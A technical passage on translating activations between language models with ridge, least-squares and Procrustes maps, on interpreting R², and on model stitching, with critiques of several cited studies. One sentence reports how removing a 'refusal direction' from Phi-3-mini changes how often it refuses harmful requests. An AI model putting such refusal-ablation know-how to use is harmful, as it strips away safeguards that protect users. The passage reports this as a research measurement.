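A layer assignment identifies where to transfer a finding, but a probe or steering vector must also be converted to the new layer's coordinates. An affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, translates activations from one layer to the other. Its accuracy on new inputs provides another test of the assignment. The simplest way to fit the map is direct matching, which makes its output as close as possible to the target layer's real activations. The alternative is to judge the map by how well the two networks perform when it joins them.

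### Pairing the activations

Direct matching takes six steps:

1. Collect texts and split them into a training set and a test set, keeping all the tokens of one text in the same set.
2. Run every text through both models and store the activations at the two chosen layers.
3. Pair the activations that belong to the same token. Row $i$ of $X$ is model A's activation and row $i$ of $Y$ is model B's.
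4. Subtract the training means $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ from the rows.
5. Find the matrix $W$ that best turns $X$ into $Y$ on the training set.
6. Predict the test activations and compare them with the real ones.

The finished map turns a new activation $x$ into $\hat{y} = (x - \mu_X)W + \mu_Y$.

When the models split text into different tokens, the last token of each text is the easiest to pair. *Ventriloquist LLMs* describes a rule that pairs every token of one model with the first token of the other that ends at the same character or later. If one model splits "unbelievable" into "un" and "believable", and the other splits it into "unbel", "iev" and "able", the rule pairs "un" with "unbel", even though the second model has read three more letters by then. Keeping only tokens that end at the same character gives fewer but cleaner pairs.

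Across 34 pairs of models, one model's output step tended to produce better text from the other's translated activations when the two models had a larger share of exactly matching tokens (correlation 0.90). Poor pairing may partly explain this, but models with similar tokens often have other things in common, such as a developer.

### Least squares, ridge and rotation

**Least squares** chooses the $W$ with the smallest total squared error:

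$$\min_W \lVert Y - XW \rVert_F^2, \qquad W = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

The linear map can be any linear transformation, including one that stretches some directions and mixes others. With fewer training pairs than dimensions, $X^\top X$ has no inverse, and infinitely many maps fit the training data perfectly.

**Ridge regression** adds a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_W \lVert Y - XW \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_F^2, \qquad W_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

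Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight on each principal direction of $X$ by $e/(e + \lambda)$, where $e$ is the sum of squared activations along that direction over the training set. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this leaves 99% of the weight when $e = 10$ and 9% when $e = 0.01$. A direction that never varies in the training data gets zero weight.

The same $\lambda$ can be a heavy penalty for one model and almost none for another, because $e$ depends on the scale of the activations. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) therefore sets $\lambda$ to 1% of the average $e$. Another common choice is cross-validation, which tests several penalties on data left out of the fit.

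**Orthogonal Procrustes** allows only rotations and reflections. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which rotates a model's activations for other languages onto its activations for English, gives the standard solution for centred data:

$$\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert XR - Y \rVert_F, \qquad X^\top Y = U \Sigma V^\top, \qquad R = UV^\top$$

The made-up layers from the first section show the difference. Model A's layer holds $(10f, q)$ and model B's holds $(f, 10q)$, where $f$ marks French text and $q$ marks questions. Fitting a map from A to B on the four possible inputs gives:

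| Map | Prediction, apart from a constant | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | $(f, 10q)$ | 1.00 |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 1$ | $(0.99f, 5q)$ | 0.75 |
| Procrustes | $(10f, q)$ | −0.60 |

Ridge regression halves the question feature because the feature is weak in A, even though it is strong in B. Procrustes can't rescale either feature, so it gets both sizes wrong.

Ridge and Procrustes are closely related because ridge's $W_\lambda$ approaches $X^\top Y / \lambda$ as the penalty $\lambda$ grows, and Procrustes computes its rotation from $X^\top Y$. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses this relation to compare the two methods for transferring steering vectors. Where cross-validation chose a large penalty, the Procrustes rotation kept 85% of ridge's steering effect.

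The better map also depends on its purpose. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares Procrustes and ridge maps on 36 pairs of languages, using models that were each trained on a single language. Procrustes was consistently better at retrieval, which tests whether a sentence's mapped activation is closest to the activation of the right sentence in the other language. But it had higher squared error, which ridge minimises directly.

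### What R² measures

$R^2$ compares the map's squared error on test data with the error from always predicting the test mean $\bar{y}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \hat{y}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar{y} \rVert^2}$$

$R^2$ is 1 for a perfect map, 0 for predicting the test mean every time, and negative for a map that does worse than that. Suppose the real values are 1, 2 and 3. Predictions of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 have a total squared error of 0.5, compared with 2 for predicting the mean, so $R^2$ is 0.75. A constant shift alone can make $R^2$ very negative. For example, predictions of 4, 5 and 6 are each exactly 3 too high, which gives an $R^2$ of −12.5.

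As with CKA, a few coordinates with extreme values can dominate $R^2$. If one coordinate has a variance of 1,000 and another 999 each have a variance of 1, a map that predicts only the large one scores 0.50. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting gives them equal weight. Another option is to fit the map only on the main directions of each layer. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* does this with, for example, 50 directions, so the map has 2,500 weights instead of millions. It computes $R^2$ over all the original dimensions, so any variance lost in the reduction still counts as error.

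Activation lengths also differ greatly between models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that typical lengths a little below the middle of each network were about 10 in Llama 3.1 8B, 40 in Qwen3.5 9B and 40,000 in Gemma 3 12B. Many researchers therefore divide every activation by its length before fitting. This stops long vectors from dominating the fit, but a coordinate that accounts for most of a vector's length before the division still accounts for most of it afterwards.

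Dividing activations by their length barely changes the fit. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, found an average $R^2$ of 0.447 with this rescaling and 0.449 without it, halfway up the network. But rescaling can still damage a finding. Phi-3-mini refused 13% of harmful requests after the removal of a refusal direction computed from the original activations, but 81% when the direction was computed from the rescaled ones. A finding is therefore worth testing with rescaled activations in its own model before translating it.

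### Maps between 20 pairs of models

*Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, is the most detailed test of such maps on specific kinds of question. It maps five larger "teacher" models to four smaller "students". The teachers are Llama 3 70B and 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Granite 8B Code. The students are Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3-mini. In three of the 20 pairs, both models come from the same family.

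The researchers took activations at the last token of each question, at 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90 of the depth of both models, which gives 16 pairs of layers per pair of models. They divided each activation vector by its length and fitted ridge maps with $\lambda = 0.1$. One set of maps used TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and another used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

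In this work, maps between layers at depth 0.75 in both models, trained on 200 questions, had an average $R^2$ of 0.343 on other TruthfulQA questions and 0.256 on other GSM8K questions. The peaks of about 0.62 to 0.68, which are easy to confuse with these averages, are for the best of the 16 layer pairs on TruthfulQA, with about 570 training questions. The peaks probably come mostly from early layers, because in the group's later study of 11 models the average $R^2$ fell from 0.62 at a quarter of the depth to 0.38 at three quarters.

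At depth 0.75, the controls averaged:

| Map | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.343 | 0.256 |
| Ridge, shuffled pairs | −0.274 | −0.218 |
| Procrustes | −0.557 | −1.290 |
| Lasso | 0.014 | – |

The shuffled control pairs each teacher activation with the student's activation for an unrelated question. Its low score shows that the ridge map learned something about how the two models represent the same question. A heavy enough penalty would make a shuffled map predict the training mean and score about 0, so the negative scores also suggest that $\lambda = 0.1$ let the map fit some noise.

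Armstrong and colleagues conclude from the Procrustes result that a rotation cannot align the models. The test is harsher than this suggests. Suppose the rotated activations have the same spread as the student's and correlate with them at $r$. The squared error is then $2(1 - r)$ times the variance, so

$$R^2 = 2r - 1$$

which is negative whenever $r$ is below 0.5. Multiplying the rotated activations by $r$ would raise the score to $r^2$. A rotation with $r = 0.22$ scores −0.56, about the TruthfulQA result, but 0.05 once scaled. The GSM8K score is below −1, which would need a negative correlation, a difference in spread or a shift in the mean. The researchers themselves attribute ridge's advantage partly to its constant term, so the control seems to have lacked one.

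A fairer comparison would centre both sets of activations and allow one overall scale factor. Sadeghi and Becker centred the activations and judged the rotation by how well probes transferred through it, a test in which scale doesn't matter. The rotation did about as well as ridge regression in 10 of 12 cases.

The failure of lasso is also weak evidence for Armstrong and colleagues' interpretation that the shared information is spread over the whole vector. Lasso penalises the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. In the software they used, a weight can start to grow from zero only if the two coordinates it connects have a covariance above the penalty, here 0.0001. A typical coordinate of a unit-length vector is about 0.016 in size with 4,096 coordinates and about 0.022 with 2,048. Two such coordinates need a correlation of about 0.29 to pass the threshold,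 and more after centring, so the penalty may have been too high for activations of this size. Also, because coordinates in the residual stream are largely arbitrary, information held in a few directions could still take many coordinates to represent.

### Correcting the student's answers

To test the maps on behaviour, the researchers took questions that the teacher answered correctly and the student got wrong. They blended the translated teacher activation $\hat{h}$, rescaled to the student's length, into the student's own state:

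$$h_{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha)\, h_{\text{student}} + \alpha\, \lVert h_{\text{student}} \rVert\, \hat{h}$$

They tried eight values of $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 10. The correction rate, the share of these questions that the student then answered correctly, averaged 25.2% over the 20 pairs on TruthfulQA (range 14.0% to 50.0%) and 25.5% on GSM8K (range 8.5% to 43.3%).

These rates are probably too high, because each is the best of 128 settings for a pair of models (16 layer pairs times eight values of $\alpha$), and the paper describes no separate set of questions for choosing the setting. If the true rate were 15% at every setting, with 100 questions and independent noise, the best of 128 would average about 24%. The actual settings share questions, so the inflation is probably smaller. Choosing the best setting also can't fully explain the rates, because with $\alpha = 0.25$ Phi-3-mini averaged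 26.5% on TruthfulQA over all teachers and layer pairs.

The paper has a shuffled control but no matching behavioural control, such as blending in the activation for a different question. Almost any shift in the activations changes some answers, and a few of them become correct. Sadeghi and Becker shifted the activations of three models in a random direction on questions the models had got wrong but sometimes answered correctly when sampled again, and between 6% and 9% of the answers became correct.

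Even if the corrections are real, they don't show that the teacher's layer can replace the student's. On GSM8K, the best setting in 99.4% of configurations was $\alpha = 0.25$, which leaves most of the student's state in place. At $\alpha = 0.8$ and above, the average correction rate was zero.

The best results also didn't come from equal depths. For Granite and Phi-3-mini on TruthfulQA, correction rates rose steadily as the researchers read later teacher layers, up to 0.90 of the depth. The student's layer mattered less, and the best results came at both 0.75 and 0.90 of its depth. Other pairs where the choice of layer made a large difference showed a similar trend, but it was weaker on GSM8K. As in the experiments by Shen and colleagues, a late layer may help because its information is more fully processed, not because it corresponds to the student's layer.

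Across model pairs, $R^2$ and the correction rate had a correlation of −0.07. Armstrong and colleagues take this to mean that the direction of the translated vector matters more than the variance explained. The correlation could also be weak because the pairs differed little in $R^2$, which makes any correlation hard to detect, and because each pair had its own set of questions. Comparing the peaks would also hide a link at a fixed layer if the best fits come from early layers and the best corrections from late ones. The result is a good reason not to rank model pairs by peak $R^2$, but it doesn't show that fit is irrelevant.

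### The collapse on a new kind of question

*Thinking in Different Spaces* reports that a map learned on one kind of reasoning fails on another. Maps trained on TruthfulQA averaged an $R^2$ of −3.83 on GSM8K, and maps trained on GSM8K averaged −1.73 on TruthfulQA. Transfer failed in both directions for every pair. The paper concludes that the two kinds of reasoning occupy orthogonal subspaces (sets of directions at right angles to each other) and that the translated activations interfere.

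The maps could fail this way even if the reasoning subspaces are not orthogonal. The smallest map, from Gemma 2 9B to Qwen2.5 1.5B, has $3{,}584 \times 1{,}536$ weights, or about 5.5 million. After centring, the teacher's activations on 200 questions vary along at most 199 of 3,584 directions. The data don't constrain the map along the other 94%, and ridge gives those directions zero weight. If mathematics problems differ from TruthfulQA questions mainly along those directions, the difference has little effect on the map's output, which stays close to the student's average TruthfulQA activation.

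Predicting that average every time would give

$$R^2 = -\frac{\lVert \bar{y}_{\text{GSM8K}} - \bar{y}_{\text{TruthfulQA}} \rVert^2}{\text{variance of the GSM8K activations}}$$

which depends only on the student. The published results fit this well. Averaging them by student gives the table below, with the range over the five teachers in brackets.

| Student | TruthfulQA map on GSM8K | GSM8K map on TruthfulQA |
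|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.63 (−2.85 to −2.39) | −1.13 (−1.19 to −1.08) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −8.05 (−8.17 to −7.87) | −3.02 (−3.23 to −2.91) |
| Gemma 2 2B | −2.78 (−3.06 to −2.51) | −1.21 (−1.31 to −1.12) |
| Phi-3-mini | −1.85 (−1.93 to −1.81) | −1.56 (−1.67 to −1.49) |

The score varies by up to a factor of four with the choice of student but hardly changes with the choice of teacher. If bad translations from the teacher caused the collapse, we would expect the score to depend more on the teacher. Scoring the constant prediction directly would settle the question without requiring new maps.

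The later study supports a similar explanation. Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps between all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models, on nine kinds of question. They set aside 200 prompts of each kind for testing and chose the ridge penalty by leave-one-out error. The table shows the average $R^2$ for layers at the same relative depth in both models. Each $\bar{y}$ is the mean for one kind of question.

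| Training data | Tested on | Depth 0.5 | Depth 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind, 600 prompts | Same kind | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| One kind, 600 prompts | Other eight kinds | −1.94 | −1.53 |
| All nine kinds, 5,400 prompts | All nine | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| All nine kinds, 600 prompts | All nine | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Eight kinds | The ninth | −0.62 | −0.55 |
| All nine kinds, 600 shuffled pairs | All nine | −1.44 | −1.07 |

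The researchers now attribute the collapse to extrapolation beyond the training data. One map worked for all nine kinds of question about as well as nine specialised maps did. This result alone doesn't prove that the kinds share a geometry, because a single map with millions of weights could contain nine unrelated rules, one for each kind.

The shuffled row gives a rough way to check whether the maps carry information to new kinds of question. A shuffled map contains no information about individual prompts, and it scores −1.44 because the nine kinds have different means. Suppose it predicts the overall mean, and all kinds are equally spread out. Predicting the mean of one wrong kind would then score about −3.2, and predicting the mean of eight other kinds would score about −1.8. The real maps scored higher, at −1.94 and −0.62 respectively, so they did carry some information.

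Sadeghi and Becker found a much smaller drop with broader training text. They fitted ridge maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 texts from Wikipedia. On other Wikipedia text, $R^2$ ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. It fell to 0.23–0.47 on restaurant and business reviews and to 0.13–0.26 on TruthfulQA answers, but stayed positive for every pair.

### Covering the finding

Fitting the map on broad text helps, but the map may still miss the directions that a particular finding uses. Armstrong and colleagues tested this by transferring two tools through maps fitted on different data. The first tool scores possible answers to a question along a direction that separates right from wrong answers. The table shows how much of the gain from the target model's own direction remained when the transferred direction was used instead, on ARC (school science questions) and TruthfulQA. The second tool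 is a probe that classifies reviews as positive or negative, and the table shows its accuracy. The target models' own probes averaged 89.5%.

| Training text for the map | ARC | TruthfulQA | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K questions only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Nine kinds of question | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Nine kinds, plus similar texts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Nine kinds, plus unlabelled texts of the tool's own kind | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

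The ARC result shows how specific the coverage has to be. The nine kinds of training text already included 600 ARC questions, but the map recovered only 16% of the gain. The tool reads a question followed by a possible answer, and the training text contained only the questions. Adding possible answers, without marking which were right, raised the recovered share to 88%.

One can estimate coverage without running the target model. Let $\delta$ be the direction to carry and $X$ the source model's centred training activations. The coverage score is the fraction of the direction's length that ridge leaves after shrinking it:

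$$c = \frac{\lVert \delta\, (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top X \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

For ARC, $c$ was 0.58 with the nine kinds of question and 0.83 with the possible answers added. Over all the runs, the rank correlation between $c$ and the share recovered was 0.71 for ARC and 0.68 for TruthfulQA, but 0.45 for reviews. Most of this correlation reflects differences between training sets. A high $c$ means the map was fitted on relevant data, but doesn't show that the two models correspond.

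### Samples, controls and layers

For least squares with $d$ input dimensions, $n$ independent samples and roughly normal data, the expected test error is the unavoidable error multiplied by

$$1 + \frac{d}{n - d - 1}$$

With a width of 4,096, a map fitted on about 8,200 samples has twice the unavoidable error, and one fitted on 41,000 samples has 11% more than the unavoidable error. Ten samples per dimension is therefore a sensible target for plain least squares. The same number of tokens from a few long documents provides much less information.

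Ridge can work with fewer samples than dimensions because activations vary mostly along a few directions. The maps above reached 0.47 with 5,400 prompts, although the widest models have 8,192 dimensions. The best way to check whether there is enough data is to refit with half of it. If the test score drops clearly, more data would probably improve the map.

A comparison by Sudakov and colleagues suggests that about 1,000 prompts is too few to fit a separate regression at each layer. They used the same prompts and relative-depth pairs to fit these regressions and a single map for all layers, which can learn from every layer's activations. Between models of similar size, the single map scored 0.73 on one retrieval measure and the separate regressions scored 0.54. The single map also had a small nonlinear part, so having more data per weight may not be the only reason it scored higher.

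At least three controls are worth running: shuffled pairs, a constant prediction of the training mean, and refits at distant layers. The refits matter most for layer matching.

The best way to choose between layers is to keep the predicted layer fixed. For example, to find the layer of model B that matches layer 12 of model A, one can predict layer 12 from each of B's layers in turn, because every score then has the same denominator. Predicting in the other direction mixes the quality of the match with how predictable each of B's layers is, and deeper layers usually score lower even at matching depths. The fixed-target comparison still favours layers of B that hold more information of every kind, so the highest-scoring layer is a candidate to test.

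A linear map's overall fit does not determine whether it preserves a particular direction. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained at most 26% of the variance on TruthfulQA answers, but truthfulness probes transferred through them kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. *VERS* (2026) gives a similar example from the Qwen3 family, where a steering direction mapped linearly from the 1.7B model shortened the reasoning of every larger model tested.

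For findings about behaviour, a more informative test is to put the translated activation into the target model and measure how much its next-token predictions change. In the later study by Armstrong and colleagues, when the map's training text lacked possible answers, pairs with smaller changes tended to recover more of the correctness gain (rank correlations of −0.64 on ARC and −0.53 on TruthfulQA).

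## Testing a match by stitching two networks together

The measures in the previous section mostly compare a linear map's output with model B's real activations. Stitching tests how well B performs when it uses that output. The early layers of A process the input, a small connector called the stitch converts the result into a form B can use, and the late layers of B produce the answer. If the joined network works nearly as well as B, then A's layer can replace B's for that task, which is the claim about function from the first section.

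### The procedure and the penalty

1. Choose a layer $l$ in A and a layer $m$ in B. Keep A's first $l$ layers and all of B's layers after $m$.
2. Freeze both parts, so that their weights can't change.
3. Put a stitch $T$ between them, usually an affine map, that turns A's activations into vectors of B's width.
4. Train only $T$.
5. Run the joined network on new inputs, and compare it with both A and B.

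A is the sender and B is the receiver. For an input $x$, the joined network computes

$$S_{l,m}(x) = B_{>m}\big(T(A_{\le l}(x))\big)$$

In a language model, B's remaining attention layers use activations from earlier tokens, so the stitch has to translate every token's activation. This is much easier when both models split text into the same tokens.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, measure the result by the stitching penalty. This is the lowest loss that any stitch of the chosen type can reach, minus the receiver's own loss:

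$$\text{penalty}(l, m) = \min_T \mathcal{L}(S_{l,m}) - \mathcal{L}(B)$$

In practice, they train $T$ by gradient descent and measure the penalty on test data. They take a penalty of zero or less to mean that A's first $l$ layers are at least as good for the task as B's first $m$. Other researchers report relative accuracy, which is the joined network's accuracy divided by B's.

Suppose A has 24 layers and a next-token loss of 2.60, and B has 40 layers and a loss of 2.40. A stitch from layer 12 of A to layer 20 of B gives a loss of 2.50. The penalty relative to B is 0.10, which raises perplexity from 11.0 to 12.2. The joined network's loss is also 0.10 lower than A's, so B's late layers add something that A's late layers didn't.

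To judge how large the penalty is, we can replace A's first 12 layers with an untrained copy and train a new stitch. If the loss is now 6.00, the untrained layers have a penalty of 3.60, and A's trained layers remove 3.50 of it, or 97%. But this doesn't show that layer 12 is the right match for B's layer 20. If a stitch from A's layer 22 has a penalty of 0.08, the test gives no reason to prefer layer 12.

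### Choosing the stitch

The stitch must be flexible enough to translate between the two networks' coordinates but too simple to solve the task itself. Most researchers use an affine map and apply it separately to each token, or to each position in the image for image networks, where it is called a 1 × 1 convolution. Even an affine map has many weights. One from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B would have about 8.3 million.

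Bansal and colleagues compare this choice with two extremes. With no stitch, even two networks that differ only in the order of their units would fail the test. Retraining all of the receiver's remaining layers allows so much change that the result can be good whatever the sender contains. In one of their tests, the results of this kind of retraining did not distinguish a trained sender from a random one.

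The type of stitch also determines which differences between layers count. CKA is unaffected by any rotation, including one that shuffles the positions in an image and so destroys its layout. A 1 × 1 convolution can't undo that shuffle, so the penalty would be high. But adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a layer lowers its CKA with other layers, while a stitch can give those coordinates zero weight. Stitching is therefore less sensitive than CKA to content that the receiver doesn't need.

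### Two ways to train it

With an affine stitch, direct matching is the least-squares fit from the previous section. Task-loss matching instead trains the stitch to make the joined network's answers good:

$$\text{Direct matching:} \quad \min_T \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert T(A_{\le l}(x)) - B_{\le m}(x) \rVert$$

$$\text{Task-loss matching:} \quad \min_T \; \mathbb{E}\,\big[\ell\big(S_{l,m}(x),\, y\big)\big]$$

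Here $\ell$ is the task's loss and $y$ is the correct answer. A variant replaces $y$ with B's output, so the joined network learns to imitate B, including its mistakes.

A map trained on the task can give much lower classification error than one matched directly to the original activations, even though it reproduces those activations less closely. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) report this in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, where they trained maps inside a single network, AlexNet, to undo the effect of turning an image upside down. They found it from the third convolutional layer onwards.

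### Baselines

A low penalty is hard to interpret without knowing what the stitch and the receiver could do with a poor sender. Four comparisons help:

| Baseline | How to run it | What a good score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained front half | Give A's first $l$ layers random weights and train a new stitch | The stitch and B's late layers can solve the task with little help from A |
| Stitch alone | Train a linear map from A's layer $l$ straight to the answers, without B | A has already solved the task by layer $l$ |
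| Self-stitch | Join B's first $m$ layers to its own later layers and train the stitch in the same way | Any gain over B comes from the extra training |
| Distant layers | Keep $m$ fixed and stitch from early and late layers of A | The test doesn't single out layer $l$ |

Bansal and colleagues ran the untrained baseline and found a high penalty, especially for late cuts. This baseline is therefore a weaker control in early layers, where the receiver still has many layers left to process the output of even random weights. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also proposes using a randomly initialised network to measure how much the stitch learns by itself.

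The same paper derives a bound on the joined network's error from kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA. High alignment alone can't guarantee a working stitch, as the lost question feature in the first section's example shows. A guarantee must also account for how strongly the receiver reacts to small differences.

### The first stitched networks

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching to find out whether different image networks contain the same visual information. They replaced the early layers of AlexNet, which sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes, with those of three networks of similar design. One was trained on ImageNet, like AlexNet, one on Places (a collection of scenes), and one on both. They trained the stitches on ImageNet images. The table shows the percentage of images that the joined networks got wrong. AlexNet on its own got 43%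 wrong.

| Cut after convolutional layer | ImageNet sender | Places sender | Sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| 3 | 46 | 50 | 47 |
| 4 | 46 | 54 | 49 |
| 5 | 50 | 65 | 52 |

Without a stitch, more than 99% of the answers were wrong. Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that the first two layers are general-purpose and interchangeable, while the fifth is more specific to the task. The difference between the ImageNet and Places senders supports this, because the two networks have similar designs. But the perfect score at the first layer is weaker evidence, since the paper reports no untrained baseline and a stitch at that point leaves almost all of AlexNet in place.

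Bansal and colleagues used the method to test whether separately trained networks learn the same things. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then replaced the first layer of one with the first layer of the other, then the first two, and so on to the end. They tested several designs, including an 18-layer and a 164-layer ResNet and an image transformer. The joined networks' error rates were at most about 3 percentage points higher than those of the originals.

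Networks trained in very different ways could also replace each other. When the sender was trained on unlabelled images, with only a final classifier trained on labels, the penalty was at most 5 points. In one such comparison on a small benchmark, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the penalty never exceeded 3 points.

In a third group of tests, a better sender improved a weaker receiver. The first layers of a network trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of one trained on 10,000. Layers from a wide network also improved a narrow one, but not the other way round. CKA can't show this asymmetry because it gives the same score in both directions.

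In the same year, Csiszárik and colleagues stitched together convolutional networks with the same design but different starting weights, and found that a single affine stitch matched them surprisingly well. They tried several types of linear map and compared least-squares fitting with task-loss training. In the experiment described in the first section, they lowered CKA while keeping accuracy high. This was an early sign that a stitch doesn't have to reproduce the receiver's normal activations.

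None of the three studies tested a match between networks of different depth. Lenc and Vedaldi joined layers with the same number in similar networks. Bansal and colleagues and Csiszárik and colleagues joined corresponding layers of networks with the same design. The 164-layer ResNet, for example, was stitched only to another 164-layer ResNet. Because the studies tested only corresponding layers, their results can't show whether a stitch between non-corresponding layers would have worked just as well.

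### What the full grid looks like

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, tested more pairs of layers by joining layers of different shapes in small ResNets. They found that stitches could reach high accuracy whenever the sender's layer came later than the receiver's, even when the two were far apart. If stitching measured similarity, accuracy should have been highest between corresponding layers.

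Stitching a late layer of A to an early layer of B can succeed because A has already solved the task by that layer. Suppose both networks decide whether a photograph shows a car. B's early layer holds three numbers between 0 and 1, for wheels, windows and headlights, and the rest of B outputs "car" if they add up to more than 1.5. A's late layer holds only its answer $c$, which is 1 for a car and 0 for anything else. If the stitch sends $(c, c, c)$ to B, the sum is 3 when $c$ is 1 and 0 when $c$ is 0. The joined network is therefore exactly as accurate as A, even though A's late layer does not represent wheels, windows or headlights.

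Because the task loss rewards confident answers, a stitch trained on it may even learn to send $(10, 10, 10)$, which B would never compute from a real photograph. B's later layers still give the right answer because they were never trained to reject such an input.

The opposite stitch, from an early layer of A to a late layer of B, usually has no such shortcut, because A has computed little by that point, the stitch is linear, and few layers of B remain to compute the rest. This suggests that a better way to read the grid is to fix $m$ and find the earliest layer of A from which the stitch works. That layer is an estimate of where A first represents what B's remaining layers require, whereas the layer with the highest accuracy may just be where A has completed its own computation.

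### Stitching networks that use different information

Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the stitches in their experiments produced representations that differed from those the receiver normally gets but gave similar results. Smith and colleagues tested this in a series of experiments in which they controlled the information available to the networks. The series included the colour-patch experiment described in the first section.

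They began with images of handwritten digits in which the background colour always matched the digit, so every 0 was on red and every 1 on green. A network could classify these images by shape or by colour. They trained one network to use shape, by giving it digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, and another to use colour, by giving it coloured backgrounds with random digits. When they stitched the colour network into the digit network and trained the stitch on the matched images, the joined network was more accurate than the digit network alone, so the penalty was below zero even though the two networks used entirely different evidence.

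Information about shape could still have passed through the colour network. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues replaced the sender's activations with thousands of artificial ones, which they made by drawing one random vector for each class and adding a little random variation. A stitch turned these into correct answers too, both in networks trained on digits and in one trained on ImageNet.

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of four stitches into 50-layer image networks, each from either another such network or noise. Stylized ImageNet is a version of ImageNet that makes texture useless for classification. The last column gives the accuracy Smith and colleagues required for success, which was the receiver's accuracy on its own task. The exception was the Stylized ImageNet receiver, which they scored on ordinary ImageNet.

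| Sender and receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Classifier | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise to ImageNet | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet to birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet to stylized | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized to ImageNet | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

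The column headings show which part of the receiver immediately followed the stitch. In the birdsong case, an ImageNet network's activations for ten classes of photograph were fed to a network trained to recognise ten bird species from their songs. A linear stitch just before the final classifier connected each class of photograph to a species. This result is weak for the same reason as the colour-patch result, which is that ten clusters only have to reach ten outputs. The noise result is more worrying because it appears as early as the third block, with much of the network still to come.

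Smith and colleagues also joined a digit network to itself but shifted all the labels by one, so that the correct answer for a picture of a 7 was "8". The stitch learned the shift, especially in later layers. Although both sides were the same network, the test rewarded the stitch for turning one digit's activation into another's.

They argue that these stitches work because the activations fall into well-separated clusters, whatever the clusters represent. Accuracy fell as they added more noise around each cluster, which supports this explanation. They don't claim that every pair of networks can be joined, as the last row of the table shows.

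These results also weaken the argument that a better sender has a better representation. Smith and colleagues stitched the digit and colour networks together in both directions, and accuracy rose at some layers each way, but the two representations can't each be better than the other. Stitching the digit network to itself also raised its accuracy, perhaps because the stitch could use the background colours that the network had learned to ignore. A negative penalty is therefore only meaningful if it is clearly larger than the gain from a self-stitch.

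The experiments all joined networks of identical design at matching points, so they provide little evidence about which layers correspond. That evidence comes from a different group.

### Task-loss matching against direct matching

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested stitching the way Kornblith and colleagues had tested CKA. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small image transformers, each from different starting weights, on photographs from ten classes. For each layer of one network, they stitched from every layer of another and checked whether the corresponding layer scored highest. They repeated this within a single network, where each layer should match itself best. The table shows the percentage of layers that each measure identified correctly.

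| Measure | ResNet, same network | Transformer, same network | ResNet, two networks | Transformer, two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on the task, scored by accuracy | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Directly matched stitch, scored by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 100 | 100 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
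| Procrustes distance | 100 | 100 | 19.2 | 18.3 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

In the transformers, task-loss stitching rated another layer of the same network as a better match for a given layer than that layer itself about three quarters of the time. Every stitch began as a directly matched map, which passed this test, so training on the task made the identification worse.

For transformers, direct matching isn't much of a solution either. Between two separately trained networks, a directly matched stitch scored by accuracy did barely better than guessing, and even CKA found the right layer only about a third of the time. The test is strict because it counts a neighbouring layer as a miss, even though neighbouring transformer layers are very similar. Still, when two language models are stitched at many layers, the best-scoring pair can't be relied on to identify the matching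 layer exactly.

#### Activations the receiver never normally gets

To find out why task-loss matching fails, Balogh and Jelasity checked whether its output looked like the receiver's normal activations. For each layer they trained a separate detector, a classifier that also gives every activation an energy score:

$$E(h) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k(h)}$$

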